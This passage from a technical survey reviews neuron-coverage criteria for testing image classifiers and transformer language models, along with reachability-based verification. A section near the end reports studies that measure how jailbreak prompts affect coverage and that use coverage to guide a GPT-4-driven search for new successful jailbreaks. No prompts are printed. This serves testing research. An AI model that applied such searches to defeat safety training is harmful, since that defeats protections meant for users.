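| VGGNet16 classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

For networks as large as VGG16, memory can be a tighter limit than time. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues store star sets in a sparse format that omits zero entries. On a local computer, their tool proved robustness properties of VGG16 with up to 3,000 pixels allowed to change. Several other tools, including nnenum, could not do this.

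### Robustness around one image and coverage of a whole domain

Many of the competition's image problems are robustness queries, where the task is to determine whether small changes to one image can change its label. We can put a coverage question in the same form by cutting the network off after a given neuron's pre-activation and treating that value as the output. These tools can then check whether the output can exceed the threshold, and a counterexample to "the neuron stays off" is a test that covers the neuron.

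Analyzing coverage over a whole input domain is usually much harder than answering a robustness query on the same network. Far more neurons can switch state over the full pixel box than around a single image, where most neurons may be fixed in one state and quick bounds can often prove it. Coverage analysis also needs a separate result for each neuron, including those that have little effect on the label, while a robustness query needs only one answer, so a tool can ignore every region where a bound already rules out a wrong label.

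Computing coverage is easier than this suggests, because ordinary tests can settle most of the coverable neurons and checking a neuron in an early layer doesn't involve the layers after it. The remaining neurons can still take a long time. The solver used by Gokulanathan and colleagues spent about 2,000 hours in total on 519 ACAS Xu neurons without deciding any of them. That solver dates from 2019, and today's tools would probably settle some of them.

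The largest networks that Serra and colleagues analysed over the full pixel box had about 1.3 million parameters. VGGNet16 has about a hundred times as many, and the language models discussed later are even larger. For such networks, a realistic aim is to get exact verdicts for small input sets or early layers, and lower and upper bounds on coverage for the rest.

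## Whether higher coverage means better tests for image classifiers

Calculating the share of a network that tests can cover is worth the effort only if coverage indicates how good the tests are. People usually assume that a test suite with higher coverage finds more faults. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on image classifiers, and most of their results are evidence against it.

Neuron coverage can be used to compare existing test suites or to guide a tool that generates new tests. Higher coverage could indicate better tests in the first case but not in the second, because a tool designed to increase coverage might do so without improving the tests.

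### Saturation

With a threshold of 0, neuron coverage (NC) often reaches its maximum after very few tests. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) needed only two inputs to reach 100% on the digit classifier LeNet-1, because most inputs activate its neurons. Any suite that includes those two inputs also scores 100%, so NC cannot rank such suites. Sekhon and Fleming also observed that tests could still reveal unusual behaviour after coverage had reached 100%.

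The 25 random digit images mentioned earlier may have covered less on their own than the nearly 100% NC reported for them. According to *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019), Sun and colleagues reached full coverage by drawing a value between 0 and 0.1 wherever an image had left a neuron inactive.

Saturation also depends on the network and the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured NC for suites of 100 images on eight networks. At a threshold of 0, NC ranged from 68% to 96% and averaged 86%. The average fell to 23% at a threshold of 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. At a high threshold, a small suite's coverage can therefore still rise, but a large suite may reach full coverage. For one malware task, Pei and colleagues found coverage below 20% with ten inputs and 100% with the complete test set.

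Finer coverage criteria saturate less. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 test images through each of ten networks. The table gives results for six of them, with k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) for different numbers of sections k.

| Network | NC, threshold 0.3 | NC, threshold 0.75 | KMNC, k = 10 | KMNC, k = 1,000 | KMNC, k = 10,000 |
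|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 54.8% | 23.8% | 95.0% | 60.2% | 35.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 82.6% | 67.1% | 90.7% | 59.1% | 24.5% |
| VGG-11 | 87.6% | 48.2% | 98.3% | 88.3% | 68.1% |
| VGG-19 | 88.3% | 41.5% | 97.7% | 86.2% | 55.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 75.4% | 99.6% | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 58.9% | 99.5% | 82.0% | 57.7% |

With k = 10 sections per neuron, the test images hit nearly every section, but with k = 10,000 they miss many. Neuron coverage (NC) falls with depth in the VGG and ResNet networks at a threshold of 0.75. It rises with depth in the LeNet networks, which doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that NC falls. A fixed goal such as 60% would therefore be trivial for some networks and unreachable for others, even with the same images.

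These experiments show that fine criteria can still give different scores to large suites. They did not measure fault detection, so they do not show that a higher-scoring suite is better.

### Suite size and adversarial inputs

Early evidence that higher coverage means better tests came largely from adding adversarial examples to a test set. Coverage rose, and researchers took this as a sign that the coverage criteria respond to inputs that reveal errors. But adding inputs of any kind can raise coverage.

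Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, separated the two effects by comparing test sets for a ResNet-20 classifier. They started with 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then added 5,000 images of one kind or the other.

| Test set | KMNC |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 other ordinary images | 64.50% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 63.83% |

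The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones did, so in this case the increase was not evidence that KMNC favours images that mislead the network.

Suite size can create a misleading correlation between coverage and the number of errors found. If a classifier mislabels 8% of images, a random suite of 100 images contains about 8 errors and a random suite of 1,000 contains about 80. The larger suite will usually have higher coverage too. Coverage and errors therefore rise together across suites of different sizes, even if coverage is irrelevant to finding errors.

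Chen and colleagues therefore compared suites of equal size. They used nine pairs of datasets and networks, mostly for images but also for speech and steering. For each combination of pair, attack method and suite size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), they built 500 suites, each with a random mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They checked whether coverage rose with the share of adversarial inputs and with the share of inputs the network got wrong.

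NC and the four criteria from *DeepGauge* generally did not show even a moderate positive correlation. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), which counts neurons that exceed their training maximum, did best of the five. Surprise coverage, which counts how many levels of difference from the training data a test suite reaches, did better than SNAC. One version had at least a moderate positive correlation on more than half of the nine pairs.

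That success may depend on the adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors and can also produce neuron outputs unlike those of the training data. A measure of unusual outputs could then correlate with errors without helping to find the mistakes a network makes on ordinary images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif et al., 2021) reports that earlier studies had found that coverage correlated with errors when test suites included adversarial inputs, but not significantly when they contained only natural ones.

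Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the successes credited to high coverage were more likely due to the search for adversarial examples. A fine-grained criterion such as KMNC divides the possible neuron outputs into many small cells. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout these cells, while natural images were sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial examples would therefore find them almost wherever it looked, whether or not the test suite had already covered those cells.

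If they are right, coverage shows where the tool has searched but doesn't help it find errors. Testing this requires comparing runs that use the same search method and differ only in how they use coverage.

### Adding coverage to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues came close to such a comparison. They took two standard adversarial attacks, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD), and added to each a term that rewards coverage. For CW, the algorithm then minimises

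(usual attack objective) + λ × (unevenness of the neuron outputs, summed over the chosen layers)

A layer's unevenness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its outputs and a uniform distribution, which measures how far the outputs are from uniform. Reducing it pushes all neurons towards the layer's average output, so previously inactive neurons turn on. The weight λ ranged from 0, which gives the ordinary attack, to 100,000.

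They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks: four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two networks that steer a car. For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between NC and the share of images on which the attack succeeded, which they treated as the defect detection rate. With eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, this gave 64 correlations.

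They also assessed how natural and impartial each suite was. They measured naturalness with scores developed for judging computer-generated images, and left out the digit classifiers because those scores suit photographs. Impartiality was how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the possible labels. They counted a correlation of 0.7 or more as strong.

| Quality of the suite | Strong positive correlation with NC | Negative correlation with NC |
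|---|---|---|
| Defects detected | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Impartiality of the predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The paper's abstract states that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, but the individual results are more mixed. Most of the correlations were weak, only one was strongly negative (−0.83), and eight could not be calculated. For the CIFAR-10 classifier ResNet-56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6. NC therefore had no reliable positive or negative relationship with defect detection. The results for naturalness are clearer evidence that higher coverage may not mean better tests.

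The attack succeeded on 65% of images on average when λ was 0, on 53% when λ was 1 and on 35% when λ was 100,000. We would expect such a drop when an algorithm has to pursue two goals at once. A term that rewarded brighter images might also have made the attack less successful, but that would not show that bright images make bad tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding coverage to an attack's objective, but weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of existing test suites. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making NC the objective of test generation, but do not call it useless.

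They attribute the biased predictions to differences between classes. Images of some classes activate more neurons than images of others, so a search for higher coverage pushes images towards those classes. *NCCR* (2025) reports that, for 1,000 digit images on three networks, a given neuron produced very similar outputs for images of the same digit. It concludes that raising coverage blindly is unreasonable, because different classes naturally have different coverage. That objection applies to the coverage of single images. A test suite can also raise its coverage by including several classes, since each class activates some neurons that the others do not.

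### Coverage-driven and gradient-based tests

In 2020 Shenao Yan and colleagues tested coverage as a target by comparing DeepHunter, a tool that uses it, with PGD, which doesn't. PGD found more errors. DeepHunter applies random changes to images, such as rotation, blurring or extra brightness. PGD uses the gradient of the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, to change images in ways that increase the loss.

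In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with a larger network, ResNet-56, and a set of higher-resolution satellite images. They also added FGSM, a faster attack that takes a single step along the gradient. In all, they used nine networks and four datasets. The gradient-based tests again caused a significantly higher misclassification rate (p < 0.001).

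This result is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems. PGD searches directly for errors, while DeepHunter changes inputs at random, so PGD would probably do better even if coverage were an excellent guide to finding errors. It would be fairer to compare DeepHunter with and without its coverage check.

The two kinds of tests also found different defects. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks to resist the gradient-based attacks, the networks' accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell (p = 0.024). Yan's group had suggested that this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which gradient-based attacks cannot do. To check, Yang and colleagues limited one version of DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels, and another to rotation, blurring and similar changes. Retraining gave no more protection against the first version than against the second.

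Testers therefore have a reason to run both kinds of tool, but the extra defects may come from DeepHunter's random changes and have nothing to do with coverage.

### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of coverage more directly in another experiment. They generated changed images with DeepHunter and kept only those that the network misclassified. They then retrained networks separately on the images that covered new neurons or sections and on those that didn't, and compared the results on 11 measures of robustness to adversarial attacks.

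If coverage identified the more useful tests, the first group should have produced better networks. None of the 11 differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The comparison could have missed a small benefit, but it avoids most of the problems in the experiments above because both groups came from the same search and contained only errors.

It concerns retraining, though, and a test that reveals a fault may not help repair it. In ordinary software, a programmer can fix a bug and leave the rest of the code alone, but retraining changes weights throughout the network. Yang and colleagues found that retraining also significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002).

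Dong, Liu and colleagues had looked for a similar link on a larger scale in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 classifiers of digits or CIFAR-10 images, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on each resulting set of adversarial examples. This gave 100 networks, including the originals. They calculated each network's coverage and estimated its robustness. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

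One of their robustness estimates, the CLEVER score, approximates how much an input must change before the label changes. Its rank correlation with NC, on a scale from −1 to 1, was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. However, they used the same test images for every network trained on a dataset, so the correlation doesn't show whether a test suite with higher coverage is better for a given network.

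In their second, more relevant analysis, they compared how much coverage each retrained network gained when the adversarial examples were added to the test set with how much its robustness changed after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion, except a negative one for top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) on CIFAR-10. The results also varied between families of networks, so the lack of correlation may not hold for other designs.

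### Counting faults instead of errors

Most of these studies count misclassified images, but one fault can cause many errors. For example, a suite with 50 mislabeled, nearly identical photographs of white cars in snow may reveal only one fault. A suite with five errors may reveal five faults and be more useful to a developer, but counting errors would rank it lower.

Faults are hard to count in a neural network because they can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Researchers can create faults deliberately, as Kim and colleagues did by damaging training setups in the dispute over NLC. Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead grouped misclassified images by visual features and type of mistake, and counted each group as one fault.

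They checked the groups by retraining the network. For each of the ten largest groups, they added 85% of its images to the training data and tested the retrained network on the other 15%. The original network had misclassified every image in these groups.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same group | Accuracy on other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer CIFAR-10 classifier | 66.6% | 27.7% |
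| ResNet-20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

Retraining on a group helped that group much more than the others, so its errors probably share a cause. It also fixed more than a quarter of the errors in other groups, which suggests that the faults overlap.

### Measuring the variety of the images

With this count of faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with three black-box measures of diversity, which use only the test images and never run the network under test. The most successful was geometric diversity. A separate, already trained network converts each image into a list of numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. If these lists are the rows of a matrix V, then

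geometric diversity = det(V·Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged. The result is the squared volume of the box with slanted sides that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. For (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which are much more alike, it is 0.01.

The researchers first checked that geometric diversity rises when a set of images becomes obviously more varied. They started with sets of 100 images from a single class and replaced images until all ten classes were present. Geometric diversity rose at every step. They dropped a measure based on file compression because it did not rise with the number of classes and took about an hour per set. They kept the third measure, which is based on the standard deviation of the features.

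The main experiment used 60 random test suites of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for each of six pairs of datasets and networks. Within each of these 30 settings, all suites were the same size and contained only natural images, which removed both earlier confounders. Geometric diversity correlated significantly and positively with the number of faults in all 30 settings, while the standard deviation measure did so in only ten.

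The next table covers the 20 settings that used LeNet-1 or LeNet-5 to classify digits, LeNet-4 to classify clothing, or the 12-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. Its averages are calculated from the published correlations.

| Measure | Average correlation with faults | Significant positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.31 | 20 of 20 |
| TKNC | 0.17 | 4 of 20 |
| KMNC | 0.12 | 2 of 20 |
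| NC | 0.09 | 2 of 20 |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | 0.06 | 2 of 20 |

This is the most direct evidence here about coverage as a measure, and most of it is unfavorable. About one result in 20 would be significant by chance alone, in either direction. The version of surprise coverage that had done well with adversarial inputs had no significant correlation in any of the 15 settings for LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and the CIFAR-10 classifier.

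However, the contrast between 20 results and two exaggerates the difference. With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. The values for geometric diversity ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, and several values for the coverage criteria fell just short of significance. A correlation of 0.31 is also modest, accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in the suites' ranks.

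Another possible objection is that a varied suite will fall into more groups whatever the network does. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped all the test images, including those classified correctly, and tested whether suites that reached more of these groups also contained more faults. In eight settings they found no significant positive correlation. This makes the objection a less likely explanation for the result, although the diversity measure and the fault count still both depend on visual features.

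Geometric diversity can't replace coverage as a stopping rule because it has no fixed maximum and adding an image can lower it, a defect for which Kim and colleagues criticised NLC. If two images have the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), adding a third with (0, 0, 0.5) reduces the diversity from 1 to 0.25. Diversity is also always zero when there are more images than features. It is better suited to choosing between test suites of equal size, for example when a team can label only 500 images.

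Coverage can also be based on the network's output probabilities instead of its hidden neurons. In experiments run by its designers and presented in 2025, one such measure worked better than most neuron criteria for judging the diversity of datasets, retraining networks and guiding test generation.

### Whether coverage tracks diversity

The idea that coverage indicates variety goes back to the first tools. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) reasoned that because every neuron affects a network's final output, maximising NC should also make the outputs more diverse. The digit experiment in *DeepXplore* gives this idea some support, because images of different digits shared fewer active neurons than images of the same digit. But Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and diversity in their natural test suites.

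These findings are compatible. A random suite of 100 images from a ten-class test set will almost always contain every class, so these suites differ only in finer ways. Coverage may be too crude to detect those differences but still be lower for a suite with no sevens. The correlation studies compared random suites from the same source, so they could not show whether coverage detects a gap that large. A tester with labelled images could find such a gap more easily by counting the labels, but coverage might help when the missing group has no label, such as photographs taken at night.

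Neuron coverage also shouldn't be held to a higher standard than ordinary software testing meets. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that code coverage is still widely used, even though research has also questioned whether it correlates with defect detection.

Even a better neuron criterion could miss gaps that the test set shares with the training set. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high coverage, by any neuron criterion, means that the tests exercise many of the features the network learned in training. A test set may do this only because it has the same biases as the training set. For example, if neither set contains cyclists in the dark, the network may have no neuron that responds to them, and then no uncovered neuron would reveal the omission. The problem is especially clear for KMNC, which gives a high score to tests that fill the same activation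 ranges as the training data.

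## Coverage in transformer language models

Most language models today are transformers, which differ from image classifiers in ways that affect how coverage works. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately.

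### Neurons, tokens and thresholds

Measuring coverage requires deciding which values in a transformer count as neuron outputs. Ren and colleagues count four sets in each block: the joined outputs of the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), the result of multiplying these by another weight matrix, the intermediate values of the feed-forward layer, and its final outputs. They exclude the queries, keys and values, three lists of numbers that the attention layer computes for each token, because they regard these as parts of the attention calculation. By this definition, the standard 12-block version of BERT has about 65,000 neurons, and the version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters has about 745,000. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts only the final outputs of the attention and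 feed-forward layers, which gives about 262,000 for the same version of Llama-2.

Each neuron outputs one number per token, but neuron coverage (NC) needs one number per test. Suppose a neuron outputs 2, −1 and −1 on a three-token text. The average is 0, the last value is −1 and the largest is 2, so with a threshold of 0.5 the neuron would count as covered only if the largest value were used. Ren and colleagues use the average, which reduces noise but can hide a strong response to one word. Zhou and colleagues use the value at the last token of the prompt. This suits models that process text from left to right, because only the last token's value can depend on the whole prompt.

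The threshold is also harder to choose. A threshold of 0 has a clear meaning for ReLU neurons, but attention outputs don't go through a ReLU and can be negative. An output of −3 affects later layers more than an output of 0.1, but only the second counts as active. The scale of the outputs also varies between models. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 for OPT-125M, 0.25 for Llama-2, 0.75 for Pythia-12B and 50 for Gemma-2-27B. Even within Llama-2, the neurons' highest outputs tend to grow from block to block, so a single threshold is stricter for early blocks than for late ones.

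Published figures for the same model therefore differ widely. For 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 at a threshold of 0.25, Zhou and colleagues report a neuron coverage (NC) of 51% in the attention layers and 77% in the feed-forward layers. Ren and colleagues report 96.6%, and *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 99%. The three studies also used different texts, so their different definitions of coverage may not explain the whole gap.

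### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues asked whether coverage responds to errors, to varied texts and to balanced classes, and whether it helps to generate tests. They mention five models in their introduction but list six in their table of models, from ALBERT with 12 million parameters to Llama with 7 billion. Most results are for BERT, which encodes a whole text at once; Llama-2, which generates text token by token; and T5, which does both. The tasks were four kinds of text classification, plus translation and summarisation.

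The seven criteria were NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, causality-aware coverage and both versions of NLC. With three thresholds for NC and three values of k for KMNC, there were 11 settings and 33 combinations of setting and model.

For the first question, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to each, such as a typing error or a replaced word. Some changes, called noise, left the model's label the same, while others, called adversarial, made it wrong. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question did not change the label, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. If coverage responds to errors and not just to new text, adding the adversarial texts to the test suite should raise it more than adding the noisy ones.

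The adversarial texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the noise did, according to the paper's abstract and first numbered finding. The results text gives 0.28%, the average gap in percentage points across 33 cases. The table shows the increases in percentage points for five of the settings, with the noise first and the adversarial texts second.

| Setting | Decoder models (such as Llama-2) | Encoder models (such as BERT) | Encoder-decoder models (such as T5) |
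|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 and 4.1 | 2.4 and 2.6 | 2.8 and 3.0 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 and 4.2 | 2.8 and 2.9 | 4.2 and 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 and 22.1 | 19.3 and 19.8 | 20.8 and 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 and 22.6 | 19.4 and 20.1 | 20.6 and 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.6 |

Some of the gaps are small because coverage was already close to its maximum. At a threshold of 0.25, the original 5,000 texts gave an NC of 1.000 for BERT, 0.991 for T5 and 0.966 for Llama-2, so neither kind of text could add much. At a threshold of 0.75, the original texts gave 0.830, 0.701 and 0.371.

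SNAC had more room to rise, but its increase may come almost entirely from the number of texts. Suppose each neuron's range comes from 5,000 texts and the suite contains another 5,000 of the same kind. A neuron's highest output across all 10,000 texts is equally likely to fall in either group, so about half the neurons will exceed the top of their range. If the suite grows to 10,000 texts, the share rises to about two thirds. Ren and colleagues measured a SNAC of 45% to 50% on the original texts, and 62% to 70% after adding the adversarial ones.

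Some differences were larger than the 0.32% average. In decoder models, the adversarial texts raised NC at a threshold of 0.75 by more than twice as much as the noise. Apart from the two versions of NLC, most of the differences that Ren and colleagues could test were statistically significant. Coverage therefore gives some information about errors, but too little for a tester to judge whether a suite exposes them. Averaging over tokens may have weakened the signal, since many of the changes affected only a word or two.

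### Variety and class balance

The criteria were better at identifying varied texts. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison that Yuan and colleagues had used to support NLC, using an original suite and two suites of altered copies. They assumed the same disputed ranking, with the original suite highest and the smaller altered suite lowest.

The abstract reports that coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 classification cases. The second numbered finding also includes translation and summarisation and gives 44 of 56, although the cases in the tables add up to 44 of 55. NBC, SNAC and causality-aware coverage followed the order in every case. NC failed to follow it only at the lower thresholds, mostly because of saturation, and the two versions of NLC followed it in only 4 of 10 cases.

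To test class balance, they compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. For BERT, NC at a threshold of 0.75 was 59.0%, 67.5% and 83.0%, so adding 2,500 texts from a second class raised coverage nearly three times as much as adding 2,500 from the first. This fits the earlier suggestion that coverage can reveal a missing class even if it doesn't reflect finer differences.

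### Guided test generation

For the last question, Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions of this procedure kept any text that raised coverage and altered it further.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
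| NBC | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

With all three criteria, the share of adversarial texts rose from 15.89% to 20.45%. This gain is given as 4.56% in the abstract but 3.35% in the introduction. The gain from NC alone is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Comparing the same alterations with and without coverage guidance is fairer than comparing DeepHunter with gradient-based attacks. However, the unguided version seems to have altered only the original texts, while the guided versions could alter the same text several times. Some of the additional errors may come from texts that had changed more. A better control would keep randomly chosen texts for further alteration, at the same rate as the guided version.

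### Jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt is designed to get a harmful answer from a model whose developers trained it to refuse. Zhou and colleagues measured how such prompts affect coverage in four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions, then added 500 prompts of one kind. In the attention layers, paraphrases of the ordinary questions raised NC by an average of 3.2% of its starting value, while jailbreak prompts raised it by 15.2%. In the feed-forward layers, the increases were 0.9% and 3.0%.

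The study did not use KMNC, NBC or SNAC, which need each neuron's range of values over the training data. Storing the internal states for 8,000 prompts, 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes.

The jump in coverage may come from unusual wording rather than harmful content. Jailbreak prompts often use odd templates and instructions, and coverage also rose in OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, which had no safety training to bypass.

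Wei and colleagues started from a suite of harmful requests rather than ordinary questions and tested three chat models with 7 billion parameters. They averaged the changes in five neuron-level measures, including NC and NLC. Adding harmless prompts to two collections of harmful requests produced average increases of 21.6% and 43.3%, while adding successful jailbreak prompts produced increases of only 9.6% and 12.9%. The two studies agree if coverage rises mainly when the added prompts differ from the rest of the suite, as jailbreaks do from ordinary questions and ordinary questions do from harmful requests.

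To make coverage specific to safety, Wei and colleagues replace neurons with the 64 directions in which a model's internal states vary most across 100 harmful prompts. The simplest of their six measures is the share of these directions along which at least one test scores above a threshold. On the first collection, the average of the six rose by 0.8% with harmless prompts and 7.7% with jailbreaks. When a suite of 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two, the six measures rose by 52% on average, while the neuron-level average rose by 1%.

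As with NLC, though, the same people wrote the requirements and the measures. For one model, Vicuna, jailbreaks raised the average by 7.63%, almost the same as the 7.62% for other harmful requests. The measures also depend on the 100 chosen prompts, so they may have no direction for a kind of harm missing from those prompts.

Zhou and colleagues also used coverage to search for new jailbreaks. GPT-4 rewrote existing ones, and the search continued from either the rewrite that added the most coverage or a random one. By the fifth round, the coverage-guided search had 32 successful prompts and the random search had 12. But the guided search already led by 6 to 2 in the first round, when coverage had little chance to affect the choice, so luck may explain part of the gap.

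*LeCov* (2024) proposes further criteria based on attention and on the model's uncertainty, and reports that they help to prioritise and generate tests.

### Why reachability is harder for text

None of these studies shows which neurons a language model's prompts could activate. Reachability analysis could in principle, but it works on continuous input sets, and text is discrete. If only one token in a prompt may vary, a tester can run Llama-2 on all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and get exact coverage without reachability analysis. Three free tokens give about 3 × 10¹³ options, and ten give about 10⁴⁵.

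Verifiers usually let a token's embedding vary continuously within a region instead. If no point in the region activates a neuron, no word in the region does either. But a neuron that looks coverable may respond only to points that don't correspond to any word, just as a neuron in an image classifier may respond only to images of static.

The attention layer causes a second difficulty. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying the numbers in one token's query by those in the other's key and adding the products. Both lists depend on the input, so the score is not a linear function of the input even if no neuron switches on or off. The softmax function then turns the scores s1 to sn into positive weights that add up to 1:

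weight i = exp(si) / (exp(s1) + … + exp(sn))

Finally, the layer multiplies these weights by the tokens' values, which also vary. The resulting sets are generally curved, so splitting them into stars can't give an exact answer.

Treating the factors of a product as independent gives loose bounds if they are related. Suppose a number in a query is q = 1 + x and a number in a key is k = 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Both range from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 for their product. The true maximum is 1, because q·k = 1 − x². Two linear bounds also hold, q·k ≤ 2q and q·k ≤ 2k. Each alone allows a product of 4, but averaging them gives q·k ≤ q + k = 2.

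*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines two bounds by writing the smaller one as an expression that contains a ReLU. The slope α that CROWN uses for ReLU then sets the mix of the two bounds, and a program can search for the best α, as α-CROWN does.

Softmax needs similar care because its weights must sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have values of 5 and 10 and each score can be anything from 0 to 1. Each weight then lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. Treating the weights as independent gives an upper bound of 0.73 × 15 ≈ 11 on the weighted sum, although an average of 5 and 10 can't exceed 10. The true maximum is about 8.7. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes such extremes exactly for given ranges of scores and uses CROWN to find the ranges.

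### What transformer verifiers can handle

Liu and colleagues tested their method on models that classify the sentiment of a text. These models had one to six layers and represented each token with 512 numbers. The tests also included TinyBERT, a compact model with four layers. The input set let the embedding of one word vary while the rest of the text stayed fixed. For each text, the researchers looked for the largest region in which they could prove that the label never changes. The table gives average times for one of their two datasets.

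| Model | Earlier method with fixed bounds | Search for the best mix of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 281 s |

On the six-layer models, the search proved regions up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's. The custom models used a simplified normalisation step that doesn't calculate a variance, which makes them easier to analyse than standard transformers. Liu and colleagues also concede that a region around one word's embedding may contain few meaningful words. They suggest combining their method with others that draw a box around the embeddings of suitable alternatives.

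An exact method exists for transformers that replace softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear. According to Liu and colleagues, it turns the problem into a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints and scales less well. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) adapts concolic testing to attention, but to test robustness rather than to raise coverage.

These verifiers also target robustness, but they bound hidden values in the process, and a coverage tool could compare those bounds with a threshold. Averaging over tokens would not complicate this, because an average is linear. The obstacle is the size of models such as Llama-2, which has 745,000 neurons by the definition of Ren and colleagues, compared with about 12,000 in the six-layer models. Each neuron has one output per token, so a coverage analysis of Llama-2 on a 100-token prompt would have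 to bound about 75 million outputs. It would also have to let many words vary at once to account for more than small changes to that prompt.

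## What coverage adds once the reachable set is known

Testers measure coverage because they can't check every input, whereas reachability analysis checks all the inputs in a set. A developer who can specify which outputs are unsafe can therefore use the reachable set to find out whether any of those inputs produces one. VeriVITAL describes this in three steps, none of which uses a coverage percentage: define the input set, compute the reachable set and check whether it overlaps the unsafe region.

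### Checking a property directly

Suppose the example network has one output, y = n3 + n4 + n5, and y must never exceed 2.1 on the full square. Exact propagation proves that n4 and n5 are always 0 and that n3 is at most 2, so y is at most 2 and the property holds. If the limit were 1.5, the property would fail, for example at (1, 1), where y = 2. NC-some, the share of neurons that some input in the set activates, is 3/5 in both cases.

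The original tests, (0, 1) and (0, −1), give outputs of 1 and 0, so they pass the stricter limit too. They also activate every neuron that any input in the square can activate, so a developer who stopped testing because coverage could go no higher would miss the violation. About 2.3% of the square violates the limit, so 1,000 random inputs would almost certainly include a violation. VeriVITAL recommends such a random search before a full reachability analysis.

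Direct verification often fails to give an answer because approximate bounds can be too loose and exact analysis can run out of time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of verification tools for aircraft collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete (always able to reach a definite answer) and scalable. Coverage doesn't solve this problem, because computing it for an input set relies on the same bounds and splitting.

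### Set size and correct outputs

Enlarging an input set can raise NC-some but never lower it. The table shows this for the example network when both inputs range from −r to r.

| r | Area compared with the full square | NC-some |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | one millionth | 3/5 |
| 1 | the same | 3/5 |
| 1.3 | 1.69 times | 4/5 |
| 1.7 | 2.89 times | 5/5 |

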